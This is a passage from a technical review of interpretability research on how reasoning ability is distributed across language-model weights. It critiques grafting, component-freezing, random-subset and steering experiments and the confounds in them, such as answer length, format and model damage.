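| Qwen 14B | 25–31 | +4.3 | 1–7 | −0.4 |
| Ministral 14B | 16–21 | +2.2 | 0–5 | −2.9 |

The layers chosen by weight change did worse in all 18 comparisons, by 7.1 points on average, and made every host model slightly or considerably worse than it was without a graft. Even a run of layers taken from the middle of the model did about as well.

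This result counts against trying to find an ability by looking for the largest weight difference, but it doesn't show that the changes in those layers were useless to the donors. In four of the six sets, weight change peaked in the first few layers, and replacing early layers alters the input to everything after them. These grafts may have failed because the host's later layers couldn't work with the altered input. The experiment also doesn't directly test Shao and Wu's ranking, because Lee and colleagues compared whole layers, whereas Shao and Wu compared types of matrix across all layers.

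### What the grafts transferred

The grafted hosts usually wrote longer solutions, so Lee and colleagues tested whether making the ungrafted hosts write more would have the same effect as grafting. Whenever a host stopped before a target length, they added the word "Wait" and let it continue. They tried two target lengths for each of five hosts. They left out the Qwen 7B host because its continuations were unrelated text and its context was too short.

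On AIME 2024, the 3B Ministral host scored 25.8% normally, 29.2% and 27.5% when forced to continue to two target lengths, and 38.3% with the graft. The Qwen 14B host scored 13.6% normally, 11.1% and 10.0% when forced to continue, and 22.2% with the graft. The graft beat both forced lengths on both AIME sets in four of the five hosts. On MATH-87, forcing the shorter length worked slightly better than the graft in the 8B and 14B Ministral hosts. So the extra length from simply making the model continue doesn't account for the AIME gains, but extra length might account for some of the gains on easier problems.

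A higher score after grafting doesn't prove that the donor's ability was in the copied weights, because a graft can evidently also help by changing how the host uses its own abilities. In the Qwen and Llama sets, nearly all the gains on AIME problems that the host hadn't solved came on problems that the donor could solve. The Ministral hosts, however, also improved on problems that neither they nor their donors had solved. In the 8B Ministral set, the graft raised AIME 2024 accuracy by 7.5 points but made the host's solutions less like its donor's than grafts from non-overlapping layers did.

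### Grafts from the checkpoints of OLMo 3

Lee and colleagues also used eight checkpoints from OLMo 3 7B's reasoning training as donors, with the original base model as the host. They copied seven layers at a time from 13 positions. Before any graft, the host solved an average of 34.7 of the 87 problems in MATH-87. The table gives the average number solved after some of these grafts, by how many steps the donor had trained.

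| Donor's training steps | Layers 0–6 | Layers 8–14 | Layers 22–28 | Layers 24–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30.0 | 35.0 | 35.0 | 36.7 |
| 4,000 | 28.0 | 37.7 | 36.3 | 42.0 |
| 8,000 | 27.3 | 41.3 | 39.7 | 42.3 |
| 12,000 | 23.0 | 44.7 | 40.0 | 33.3 |
| 20,000 | 23.7 | 47.3 | 39.7 | 25.7 |
| 30,000 | 22.7 | 40.7 | 40.0 | 14.0 |
| End of training | 22.3 | 41.7 | 44.7 | 12.3 |

The last column clearly shows the layers becoming less compatible with the host. Copying layers 24–30 from the checkpoint at 8,000 steps improved the host's score, but copying them from the final checkpoint reduced it to about a third of its original value, even though the donor had become better at maths over the same period. Someone with only the final checkpoint would have concluded that these layers contribute nothing to reasoning, or even harm it.

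The table also weakens the case for layers 8–14, whose displacement closely followed the model's early progress. The gain from copying them peaked at 14.6 percentage points at 20,000 steps, then fell to 8.0 by the end of training, when layers 22–28 did better. Layers 8–14 were the best of the 13 positions for only two of the eight donors and tied for best for a third. On AIME, the host began with only 9 and 6 correct answers out of 120, and grafting layers 8–14 from any checkpoint added between 2 and 8 points, with no consistent trend over training.

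### Copying selected weights, neurons and heads

Yang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonAny*, chose individual weights instead of whole components. They ran the reasoning model on reasoning data and scored each weight $\theta_j$ by the average size of its gradient,

$$I_j=\mathbb{E}\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_j}\right|$$

where $L$ is the loss. Then they added the reasoning model's weight differences to the base model, but only for the weights with the highest or lowest scores. With the lowest-gradient weights, Qwen2.5-7B reached 83.18% on GSM8K when they used a tenth of all weights and 70.79% with a smaller share. With the highest-gradient weights, its performance collapsed. They saw the same contrast in Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, and concluded that reasoning lies mostly in weights with small gradients.

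A simpler explanation is that altering only weights with small gradients may leave the base model working much as before, because small changes to those weights have little effect on the loss. Altering a selection of the most sensitive weights, without the changes that accompanied them in the donor, may break it. The relevant measure is therefore how far the scores exceed the base model's own score under the same conditions. As a rough guide, a safety-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 69.42% with no reasoning weights added. Compared with that, 70.79% is unremarkable, but 83.18% is harder to dismiss.

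The 7B Qwen comparison may also use the wrong base model. DeepSeek trained its 7B Qwen distillation from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but Yang and colleagues describe the base as Qwen2.5-7B. If they subtracted the general model's weights, the result would also include the differences between the general and maths models. This wouldn't affect their 14B and Llama results.

The complete method combines the reasoning model's low-gradient changes with a specialist model's high-gradient ones. With the safety-tuned model as the specialist, the combined model scored 86.28% on GSM8K, close to the reasoning model's 87.23%. But on MATH-500 it scored 69.4%, below both the safety-tuned model's 74.0% and the reasoning model's 86.2%. High accuracy on school maths problems is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning model's full ability has carried over.

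In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) copied the weights of single attention heads and MLP neurons from instruction-tuned Llama models into their base models. For each instruction, such as writing entirely in English capitals, they found a direction in the tuned model's activations that was associated with following it. They then measured how much each copied component closed the gap between the two models along this direction. For comparison, they also copied activations from the tuned model instead of weights.

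Copying activations picked out heads in the middle layers, while copying weights picked out neurons in early layers. Disabling a few of the heads sharply reduced accuracy, but copying their weights into the base model restored little of it. Disabling the neurons also hurt performance, and copying their weights restored much more of the behaviour. Sun and colleagues conclude that the heads mostly gather and pass on a signal that the neurons create. A model can therefore depend on a component even if little of the ability was learned in that component's own weights.

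Each head's graft included its query projection and its block of the output projection, so grafting the output projection was not enough to restore the behaviour on this task. Incompatibility may again be part of the reason, because Sun and colleagues did not graft the key and value projections, which several heads share.

Testing every neuron in the 3B model took about 25 hours, so they also tried a quick estimate, $\sum_j \Delta\theta_j\,\partial F/\partial\theta_j$, where $F$ measures how closely the activations match the direction. The estimate took six seconds, and its top 1,000 neurons included 80% of the full test's top 1,000, though only 49% in the 13B model. A weight with a tiny gradient adds almost nothing to this estimate, so the estimate would tend to miss the kind of weights that Yang and colleagues credit with reasoning. The two results don't directly contradict each other,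 because the teams took gradients of different quantities in different models.

### Designing a graft test

A graft into an instruction-tuned host does two things at once. Where $W_{\text{donor}}$ replaces $W_{\text{host}}$,

$$W_{\text{donor}}-W_{\text{host}}=(W_{\text{donor}}-W_{\text{base}})-(W_{\text{host}}-W_{\text{base}})$$

so it adds the donor's training and removes the host's. To separate these, one can also copy the same layers from the base model into the host. If that raises accuracy just as much, the host has benefited from losing some of its instruction tuning. Lee and colleagues report no such control.

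One could instead add the donor's weight difference to the host's weights, which preserves the host's own training. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) does this with models trained on new documents mixed with ordinary training text. It subtracts the weights of a second model trained only on the ordinary text, rather than the base model's weights, to remove that text's effect. This requires an extra training run.

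The control grafts should match the component in size and, where possible, in kind. The query projection is a natural control for the output projection because the two have the same shape in the Qwen2.5 models. As with reversion, it may be better to treat the value and output projections as one component and compare them with the query and key projections. In the R1 pairs, another control would be to scale up the base model's own output projections. If this raised the AIME score as much as the graft did, the graft's success would not depend on the finer details of the copied weights.

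Held-out problems matter most when an investigator tries several grafts and reports the best. Suppose 13 grafts are equally good, but chance makes each score vary by about 5 points. The top scorer will look about 8 points better than it is, on average. Scoring it again on a second set of problems removes this bias, provided nobody used that set to choose the graft.

Scores vary by chance from run to run. In the OLMo experiment, the ungrafted host solved 30, 39 and 35 of the 87 problems in three runs, and copying layers 8–14 changed the score by between −4.6 and 24.1 percentage points. Generating more answers to the same 30 AIME problems reduces this kind of noise, but it can't show whether the gain would extend to other problems.

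The last control is the reverse graft, which copies the host's version of the component into the donor. When the host is the donor's base model, this is the same as reversion. Lee and colleagues tried grafts in both directions with UltraMedical, a medical model trained from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Copying layers 13–18 from the medical model into its parent raised accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, from 63.2% to 69.6%, about two thirds of the way to the medical model's 73.0%. Copying the parent's layers 13–18 into the medical model caused no clear loss of accuracy, which rose by 0.9 points (95% interval −1.3 to 3.0). The changes in these layers were therefore sufficient for much of the improvement but not necessary for it, probably because other layers had learned much of the same material. Lee and colleagues didn't copy other sets of six consecutive layers from the medical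 model, so other layers might have given similar results in both directions.

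## Training one component alone

A graft can fail simply because the copied weights don't work with the rest of the model they are copied into. Training the component in place avoids this problem. One starts from the base model, freezes every weight outside the component, and fine-tunes as usual, so the component learns to work with the weights around it. Recovery is again a share of the full gain, here the gain from the same training with nothing frozen.

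High recovery shows that the component can carry the ability when the other weights stay frozen at their base-model values. The component may not carry the ability in a model whose weights all trained together, because freezing the other weights forces all the learning into that component.

A model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, turns an input $x$ into $abx$. Both weights start at 1, and the correct output is $4x$. Training either weight alone raises it to 4, so each has a recovery of 100%. If both train in small steps, their gradients stay equal and both stop at 2. Keeping only $a$'s change from that run gives $2x$, a third of the gain, even though training $a$ alone achieves all of it.

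### The freezing test

After grafting the output projection stopped helping at 7B, Shao and Wu switched to training the model with some parts frozen, because training lets the normalization gains adapt. They trained the 14B and 32B Qwen2.5 models on 1,000 worked solutions, varying which parts they froze.

The experiment never trained the output projection alone. The paper describes the main condition as training the output projection and the normalization, but that condition also trained the embeddings and the output head, because training failed to converge without them. At 32B, the embeddings and head have about 1.56 billion weights, nearly as many as the 1.68 billion in the output projections. At 14B, they have more weights than the output projections, which have only 1.26 billion.

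| Model and parts trained (normalization gains included) | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, before training | 16.7% | 83.6% | 48.5% |
| 32B, embeddings and head | 20.0% | 75.6% | 44.4% |
| 32B, embeddings, head and output projection | 36.7% | 89.0% | 52.0% |
| 32B, embeddings, head and all attention projections | 30.0% | 88.6% | 52.5% |
| 32B, everything | 36.7% | 90.6% | 59.1% |
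| 14B, before training | 13.3% | 81.0% | 44.9% |
| 14B, embeddings and head | 13.3% | 72.2% | 41.4% |
| 14B, embeddings, head and output projection | 26.6% | 84.8% | 48.5% |
| 14B, embeddings, head and all attention projections | 23.3% | 85.4% | 49.0% |
| 14B, everything | 26.6% | 87.2% | 53.0% |

Measured from the starting model, the condition with the output projection recovered these shares of the gain from full training:

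| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32B | 100% | 77% | 33% |
| 14B | 100% | 61% | 44% |

The AIME figures depend on very few problems. The 32B model went from 5 out of 30 correct to 11, and the 14B model from 4 to 8. Fisher's exact test, as used for the grafts, gives p-values of 0.14 and 0.33, so a recovery of 100% is only a rough estimate. On MATH-500, which is more informative, the 32B model solved 27 more problems than before (p about 0.02) and the 14B model solved 19 more (p about 0.13).

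GPQA Diamond, a 198-question selection from GPQA, gives the least support to the hypothesis. At 32B, the condition with the output projection added 7 correct answers, and full training added 21. If the output projection were the single module for reasoning, training the other 29.6 billion weights should have added little. The difference probably doesn't come from scientific knowledge, which these questions also test, because 1,000 examples can't have taught the model much science. The difference of 14 answers could also be due to chance.

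Training only the embeddings, head and normalization lowered MATH-500 scores by 8.0 points at 32B and 8.8 at 14B. Training the output projection as well raised the scores by 13.4 and 12.6 points, but more than half of each increase only offset the earlier loss. Fitting long solutions with little more than the vocabulary matrices was evidently a bad way to train, and also training almost any matrix inside the layers might have helped. One could measure what the embeddings and head contributed to the final scores by restoring their original weights in the trained model and testing it again.

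### The missing comparison

When Shao and Wu trained the query, key and value projections as well as the output projection, scores barely changed on MATH-500 and GPQA and fell by one or two problems on AIME. They concluded that the added projections contribute little or even do harm. But if either set of weights can learn the task alone, adding the other will look useless, whichever is trained first. In the two-weight model, training $b$ likewise adds nothing once $a$ has been trained to 4.

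No run trained another attention or MLP matrix with the output projection frozen. The query projection would again be the natural control at 32B. An MLP control could train the down projections of 12 layers, which have 1.70 billion weights, within 2% of the number in the output projections of all 64 layers. Training a random 5.4% of the weights in every matrix would also match that number. In each control, the embeddings, head and normalization should be trained too, as they were with the output projection.

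If the query projection recovered 20% of the MATH-500 gain and the output projection 77%, Shao and Wu would have good evidence that the output projection learns this task more easily. If both recovered about 75%, the freezing test would show only that 1.7 billion weights spread across the model are enough to recover most of the gain. The speed benefit would remain in either case, since at 32B, training with the output projection ran about 3.5 times as many steps per second as full training.

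### Training loss and memorization

When Shao and Wu trained every weight, the training loss showed what they call clear signs of overfitting, and they thought the model was probably using its large MLPs to memorize the examples. When they trained the output projection instead, the loss curve was smoother and more stable. They thought this and the good scores suggested that the model was learning to reason instead of memorizing.

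The training loss alone can't show whether a model memorized its examples or learned something general, because a model with ten times as many free weights will usually fit the same 1,000 examples more closely in either case, especially over five passes. Overfitting means that performance on unseen problems gets worse as the fit to the training data improves. Here, the fully trained model had the best score, or tied for it, on all three benchmarks at both sizes. It may well have memorized some solutions, but these scores show no sign that memorization displaced reasoning. A direct test would be to train on 900 of the examples and compare the loss on them with the loss on the 100 held out.

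When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only part of a model on pairs of better and worse answers, the training loss was consistently lower than when they trained every weight, and the test scores were as good or better. Their loss measured preferences between answers, not the prediction of worked solutions, so the two curves aren't directly comparable. But the result suggests that a low training loss doesn't necessarily mean too many weights were trained.

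### Retraining the weights that changed

Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether training only the weights that reinforcement learning visibly changes is enough. They first trained a model in full and recorded which weights had changed. They then repeated the training from the same starting model, with the same data and settings, but set the gradients to zero for every weight that had not changed.

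The restricted training was tested with two methods: DPO, which trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and PRIME, a form of reinforcement learning that also rewards intermediate steps. After DPO, the average score on five tests of logic, science and maths was 41.9 with the restricted training and 40.3 with full training. After PRIME, the MATH-500 score was 72.2 with the restricted training and 69.8 with full training. Much of that difference came from the hardest problems, where the scores were 45.5 and 40.3.

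The two final models also had similar weights. Within the tolerance of 0.00001 that caused problems earlier, 94.0% of the weights matched after DPO and 90.5% after PRIME. Much of that agreement is automatic, because the frozen weights match wherever full training left them unchanged. In the released PRIME model, 77% of the weights were unchanged. If the same share applied here, only about 59% of the trainable weights matched.

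With a looser tolerance of 0.0001, all the weights matched, and Mukherjee and colleagues describe the models as nearly identical. But reinforcement learning changes weights so little that many of the starting model's weights might also match the fully trained model's at this tolerance. At a learning rate of 0.000001, typical for such training, a weight that moves steadily in one direction needs about 100 steps to change by 0.0001. Comparing the starting model with the fully trained one at the same tolerance would show how much of the agreement existed before training.

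The retraining shows that the changed weights are sufficient, but the main experiments didn't test whether a random set of equal size would have worked as well. Mukherjee and colleagues found the changed weights spread fairly evenly over nearly all the layers and matrices, with the normalization gains as the main exception. Some of this pattern may come from rounding, but whether or not it does, the pattern doesn't single out the output projection.

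### Random subsets

Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) ran a version of the missing control in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*. They chose 1% of the weights in every matrix at random, froze the other 99%, and used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on maths problems and sorting lists of names. They repeated this with 20 different random selections of weights, and nearly all of them matched or beat full training.

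Any two of these subsets shared about 0.5% of the weights that appeared in at least one of them, the overlap expected by chance. Performance remained reasonably good with as few as 0.05% of the weights and fell sharply at 0.01% and below.

A little algebra makes this less mysterious. For a small change $\Delta\theta$ to all the weights, the model's outputs change by about $J\,\Delta\theta$, where $J$ records how sensitive each output is to each weight. Training only a subset $S$ can have the same effect if there is a solution to

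$$J_S\,\Delta\theta_S=J\,\Delta\theta$$

where $J_S$ keeps only the columns of $J$ for the weights in $S$. Suppose the outputs need to change in only $r$ independent ways. Then $r$ weights can be enough, provided that they affect the outputs in $r$ independent ways. Adewuyi and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning keeps $r$ small by limiting each update, and that each important direction involves many weights, so a random subset will include enough of them.

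Their estimate of $r$, about 44 for the 0.5B model, is less convincing than the general argument. It is based on 150 gradients saved during one training run, which can't span more than 150 directions, however many the task involves. Performance also broke down at around 49,000 trainable weights, about 1,100 times the estimate, so the theory doesn't predict where the breakdown occurs.

The equation helps explain the learning rates that Adewuyi and colleagues used. If every weight has similar influence, each weight in a subset of 1% must move about 100 times as far for the subset to have the same effect as the full set. Their learning rates were 0.000001 for full training, 0.0001 for 1% of the weights and 0.001 for 0.1%, as this rule suggests. The match is poorer for the smallest subsets.

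For the freezing test, Shao and Wu report a single learning rate of 0.00001 and say that they didn't tune the settings. The runs with fewer free weights may have needed a higher rate. If so, the recoveries understate what the output projection can do. A rate that was too low might also partly explain why training failed without the embeddings and head. A fair comparison would tune the learning rate separately for each component, using problems that don't count towards the final score.

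The random subsets don't prove that the output projection is dispensable, because each contained 1% of every output projection. In the 1.5B model that is about 660,000 weights, which could conceivably account for most of the result. Freezing all the output projections and drawing the random subset from the remaining matrices would rule this out.

Location still made some difference, since training only the first layer or only the last worked less well than training a random subset in every combination of model and task. Adewuyi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that performance depends mainly on how many weights are trained, not which ones. Their comparison suggests a narrower conclusion, that many different subsets work if they are spread through the network. Training a subset also collapsed more often than full training. The runs were short and used small Qwen2.5 models, whose maths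 scores can rise a lot even with random rewards, so the gains may have required less learning than the long solutions in the freezing test.

### Halves, adapters and a frozen output projection

Zhu and colleagues separately trained two non-overlapping sets of weights, the principal weights and the rest. They also extended those reinforcement learning runs on the 1.5B R1 distillation from 320 to 500 steps. The scores are averages over four maths benchmarks, and the shares exclude the embeddings and output head.

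| Weights trained | Share of weights | Average after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 58.6 |
| Principal half | 50% | 55.4 |
| Other half | 50% | 56.9 |
| Non-principal or small weights | 74% | 58.4 |
| Random selection | 74% | 56.9 |

Training the non-principal and small weights scored 1.5 points higher than training a random selection of the same size, so the choice of weights may matter even when most are trainable. But the random selection did no better than the non-principal half, which had far fewer weights. Each row reports a single run, so differences this small could come from the random seed. Zhu and colleagues don't give the starting model's scores with these results, so one can't calculate recoveries. If full training gained only a few points, a gap of three points would be a large share of the gain.

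LoRA adapters are another way to restrict training. Zhu and colleagues cite *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 report by John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, which found that even rank-1 adapters can match full reinforcement learning. For a 5120 × 5120 matrix, such an adapter has 10,240 trainable numbers instead of 26.2 million. Zhu and colleagues also compared ordinary LoRA with PiSSA, which initializes its adapters from the matrix's largest singular directions. PiSSA brought no clear improvement, and its training often collapsed at higher learning rates.

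All of these sets include some weights from the output projection. In *Reasoning-Preserving Fine-Tuning of Post-RL LLMs with Null-Basis LoRA*, Fang, Tzou and colleagues (2026) compared four choices of matrices to adapt, none of which included it. They wanted to teach new tasks to models that had already learned maths by reinforcement learning, without making them worse at maths. Their adapters could respond only to input directions that the models hardly used when solving maths problems.

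| Matrices with adapters | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Query, key and value | 72.9% | 66.3% |
| MLP up and down | 80.9% | 84.8% |
| Query, key, value and MLP up | 80.7% | 84.9% |
| All five | 81.2% | 85.4% |

The scores are averages over eight sets of commonsense questions, with a separate training run for each set. Adapting two MLP matrices came within a point of adapting all five, so a model can learn these tasks well without any change to its output projections. This contradicts any general claim that new abilities must enter through the output projection. It doesn't refute the narrower claim about reasoning, because answering a commonsense question after fine-tuning is a different skill from working through a long proof.

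These results also don't show that such abilities are located in the MLP. At equal rank, the MLP adapters in the 3B model have about four times as many trainable weights as those on the query, key and value projections. Some of the attention-only runs also look like training failures. The 3B model scored 44.9% on ARC-Easy, below its 54.4% on the harder ARC-Challenge and below the 79.8% that the smaller model scored on ARC-Easy with the same matrices adapted. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to a passage, the attention-only adapters scored 93.2%, just a point below adapters on all five matrices. With a different learning rate, they might have caught up on other tests too.

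### Many sufficient sets and a claim about one

A successful freezing test is stronger evidence that a component is special when fewer other components would pass. Suppose the output projection would certainly pass if it were the special site of reasoning. If 19 out of 20 arbitrary sets of the same size would also pass, its success multiplies the odds that it is special by only $1/0.95$, or about 1.05. If only 1 in 20 would pass, its success multiplies the odds by 20. The experiments with random subsets suggest that success can be common, at least in small models and on easier tasks, but nobody has measured the rate in Shao and Wu's setting.

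If even one model learned to reason equally well with its output projections frozen, they would not be the "single" place where training can add the ability. They could still be the "most important" one, because training them might be faster, require fewer weights or lead to a higher score than training other components of equal size. Testing this would require the matched runs.

The reverse experiment, training everything except the output projections, would be just as useful. Full training at 32B raised MATH-500 from 83.6% to 90.6%. If the model still reached about 90% with its output projections frozen, it wouldn't need to change them to learn this kind of reasoning. If it stayed near 84%, but reached about 90% when the query projections were frozen instead, that would be stronger evidence for Shao and Wu's claim than their original test.

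## What the score may be measuring instead

After reverting, copying or training a component, researchers score the model, usually by the share of problems it answers correctly. Things other than reasoning ability can also change this score. The altered model may write more, format its answers so that the scoring program can read them, or suit the prompt better. It may have suffered general damage, or the change may have triggered an ability that the base model already had.

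### Longer answers

Longer answers give a model more room to calculate and check, so they can raise its score even if no single step improves. When Shao and Wu copied the output projection, answers grew longer in both the 1.5B and 7B models, but the score rose notably only in the 1.5B model. This suggests that the output projection affects how much the model writes more than how well it reasons.

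Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, found one source of the extra length in the 7B pair, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its R1 distillation. They kept the tuned model's attention, embeddings and normalization gains, and put back the base model's MLPs. Then they trained a small network beside each MLP to supply what was missing:

$$\text{MLP}_{\text{tuned}}(x)\approx\text{MLP}_{\text{base}}(x)+T(x),\qquad T(x)=W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}})+b_{\text{dec}}$$

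They call $T$ a transcoder adapter. Each layer's adapter has 8,192 features, and an active feature adds some multiple of its own fixed vector to the residual stream. Training penalized activity, so the adapter they studied most closely averaged only 1.4 active features per layer at each token. Models with adapters wrote answers as long as the tuned model's and typically recovered 50% to 90% of its gain in accuracy.

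Hu and colleagues used a language model to classify 7,000 of the features by the text that activated them and the words they promoted. It labelled 8.6% as specific to the behaviour of reasoning models, such as hesitating and checking, about 48% as general language, and 37% as technical content in maths, science and code. Hu and colleagues suggest that the training may have worked more by adding knowledge of these subjects than by adding reasoning mechanisms. The counts are weak evidence for this, because a few features can have a large effect, and a feature that responds to equations may well help to solve them.

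Their experiments on hesitation are more informative. They found 4,812 features that promote words such as "wait" and "hmm", and 811 that respond to fixed positions in the chat template. Together these make up 2.4% of all features, but removing them cut the average answer from about 7,800 tokens to 3,500. Removing even 50,000 random features had a smaller effect. Accuracy stayed the same on MATH-500, GPQA Diamond and AMC 2023, a maths contest easier than AIME. On AIME 2025 it fell from 26% to 20%, so the extra text may help with the hardest problems.

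The model doesn't necessarily hesitate because it has made a mistake. On one AIME problem, it correctly found that the two bases it was looking for add up to 70, then wrote "Wait". Hu and colleagues traced the features that led to that word. The answer 70 made no meaningful contribution, and they found no features that checked it. A component that mainly produced such hesitation could double the length of a model's answers while adding little to its accuracy on most benchmarks.

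Comparing a model's long answers with its short ones won't show whether length helps, because hard problems tend to get longer answers. In *When Reasoning Meets Compression*, Zhang, Kwek and colleagues (2025) found that the 70B R1 distillation's accuracy on AIME 2024 was 88.9% among the shortest 30% of its answers and 11.1% among the longest 30%, but length probably didn't cause most of those errors.

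A better control changes the length directly and keeps the problems the same. Researchers can lengthen the unaltered model's answers, as Lee and colleagues did with their ungrafted hosts, and shorten the altered model's answers by suppressing hesitation words. If the two models then score the same at similar lengths, length is enough to explain the gain.

### Answer format and prompts

A scoring program has to find the final answer before it can mark it, so

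$$\text{score}=P(\text{readable})\times P(\text{correct}\mid\text{readable})$$

Suppose the program can read 60% of a base model's answers and half of those are correct, so the score is 30%. If a graft makes 90% of the answers readable and half of those are still correct, the score rises to 45%, although the maths may be no better. A fall in the number of unreadable answers reveals this problem. To test for it, a person or another model can look for the final answer in the saved text and mark it again. Comparing accuracy among readable answers alone is less reliable, because models are more likely to run out of space on hard problems.

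The prompt can affect the score as much as the weights do. Hu and colleagues also tested the 7B distillation with its MLPs reverted and no adapters. It scored 56.0% on MATH-500 when they gave it only the problem, and 29.4% when they put worked examples before it, with the same sampling randomness. On AMC 2023, the score fell from 35.5% to 12.5%.

The chat template can also affect length. When Hu and colleagues added only the hesitation features to this reverted model, it wrote "wait" 1.5 times per thousand tokens. The rate was 0.2 with only the template features and 8.2 with both sets. The hesitation features therefore have much more effect when other features respond to the template, and the same model might hesitate less with a different template. If a component's apparent contribution changes greatly with the prompt, the result describes the component and that prompt together.

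Research on activations has the same problem with format. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, gave Qwen3-14B questions meant to require deduction, induction or abduction (choosing the best explanation). A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. But each type came from a different dataset, so the probe could succeed by recognizing the dataset. When the researchers removed everything in the activations that they could predict from the dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the response, the probe's accuracy fell to about 33.5%, close to the 33.3% expected by chance.

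The score was bound to fall. The dataset determined the reasoning label exactly, so removing information about the dataset also removed information about the label. The activations might still have contained real differences in reasoning, and Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that they may have removed genuine signal. But their result shows that the original 100% was not evidence of separate reasoning modes. A fairer test would use questions from one dataset, in one format, that call for different kinds of reasoning.

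### General damage

Lower accuracy after a reversion, or no gain after a graft, may mean only that the model no longer works properly. The 7B distillation with reverted MLPs, for example, wrote short answers and did about as well as the base model overall, with moderate gains on some maths tests. Hu and colleagues concluded that the changes to attention and embeddings alone couldn't account for the reasoning.

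If they are right, this is a problem for Shao and Wu's hypothesis, because the model still had all its tuned output projections. But 31.6% of its answers broke down into repetition, compared with 0.2% for the intact distilled model. The tuned attention weights may have contained useful changes that didn't work with the old MLPs.

Shao and Wu blamed a mismatch in normalization gains when their graft failed at 7B. Hu and colleagues retrained the gains of their reverted model on a million tokens, and its average score over four benchmarks rose only from 29.4% to 29.9%. So retraining the gains doesn't easily repair a mixed model of this size. This isn't quite a test of Shao and Wu's explanation, because the reverted model contained all the tuned attention matrices and had started with the tuned gains.

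Hu and colleagues counted a response as broken if any repeated phrase of one to five tokens filled more than a quarter of a 200-token stretch. They cut the response off where the first such stretch began, then looked for a final answer in what was left. Without a rule like this, a damaged model can appear to think for longer. For example, Shao and Wu's MLP graft produced longer responses than the full distillation but solved nothing.

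Length, accuracy and damage can also change together. *Thinking Leakage* (2026) pushed the activations of three base models away from a direction associated with thinking aloud. In MiniCPM4.1-8B, the strongest push lowered accuracy from 18.0% to 7.4% and shortened responses from 10,268 tokens to 7,620, but it also raised the loop rate from 31.7% to 70.9%. With that many loops, we can't tell from the fall in accuracy how much the model had depended on thinking aloud.

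Repetition and nonsense are the most obvious signs of damage, but a model can lose accuracy while still writing fluently. Measuring something the tuning was not meant to improve, such as the model's error on ordinary text or its score on easy questions the base model already answers, helps detect this. If these results get worse along with the maths, the component may matter for everything the model does. Another check is to add random changes of the same size to the same matrices. If they lower the maths score as much as the reversion did, the loss doesn't show that the learned change was important.

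### Triggering an ability the base model already had

A base model may have an ability but rarely use it. Fine-tuning could then raise the score by making the model use the ability more often, much as random rewards made Qwen2.5-Math-7B write more Python. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin et al., 2025) argues that this accounts for much of what reasoning models learn.

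They first collected reasoning text from a tuned model and grouped the sentences into 5 to 25 categories, such as planning the next step or doing arithmetic. For each category they trained a steering vector, which they added to the base model's activations at one layer to make that kind of sentence more likely. They also trained a general vector to capture features common to all the reasoning text, such as writing in the first person.

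The base model then generated the answer while the tuned model processed the same text. At each token, the tuned model's activations indicated which category should come next, and the researchers added the matching vector to the base model. They tried the vector at several strengths and kept the resulting next token to which the tuned model gave the highest probability. On MATH-500, they steered between 9% and 16% of tokens.

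| Base model | Tuned model | Base | Steered | Tuned | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1 distillation | 66.2% | 68.4% | 78.6% | 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | R1 distillation | 27.8% | 29.6% | 79.8% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | R1 distillation | 59.1% | 74.6% | 85.7% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1 distillation | 59.4% | 74.6% | 86.0% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 63.4% | 84.4% | 86.4% | 91% |

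QwQ-32B is a reasoning model from the Qwen team, trained partly by reinforcement learning. The last two rows also give some idea of the noise, since the two scores for Qwen2.5-32B differ by four points.

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that base models already have most of the reasoning mechanisms, and that further training mainly teaches them when to use each one. To test whether timing matters, they ran the QwQ pair with parts of the method removed. The general vector alone raised accuracy from 63.4% to 76.8%. Adding the category vectors in a random order gave 77.8%, and replacing them with random vectors gave 77.2%. The full method reached 84.4%. Choosing the right category at the right moment therefore added about 7 of the 21 points, while the general vector, which is the same for every category, accounted for 13.

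The base model also had more help than the phrase "without any weight updates" suggests. The tuned model chose among candidate tokens, so it could sometimes pick the one that led to the right answer. Trying more steering strengths gave it more candidates, and for Qwen2.5-14B a wider search raised recovery from 39% to 58%. The steering vectors also came from training on the tuned model's text. Adding a fixed vector at every token is equivalent to adding a trained bias to the output projection or the down projection, so training the vectors is close to a very small fine-tuning run.

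In a 2026 revision, Venhoff and colleagues had a small trained network set the strength of the steering. They also replaced the step-by-step reasoning prompt with a bare question. Steering then recovered about 76% of the gap for models trained by reinforcement learning, but only about 11% for distilled ones. One problem that Qwen2.5-32B solved only with steering was to find the largest possible value of $|a|+|b|+|c|$ when $|ax^2+bx+c|\le1$ for every $x$ from 0 to 1. The steered model first arrived at 1, wrote that this seemed too low, tried other values and found the correct answer, 17.

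The new prompt makes it clearer that any reasoning style comes from the steering, but it may also widen the gap between the base and tuned models. Only the tuned models were told to reason step by step, and giving the base models the same instruction might have closed part of the gap. Some of the recovered accuracy may also come from format. In the smallest pair trained by reinforcement learning, 28% of the steered tokens on MATH-500 belonged to a category for stating the final answer.

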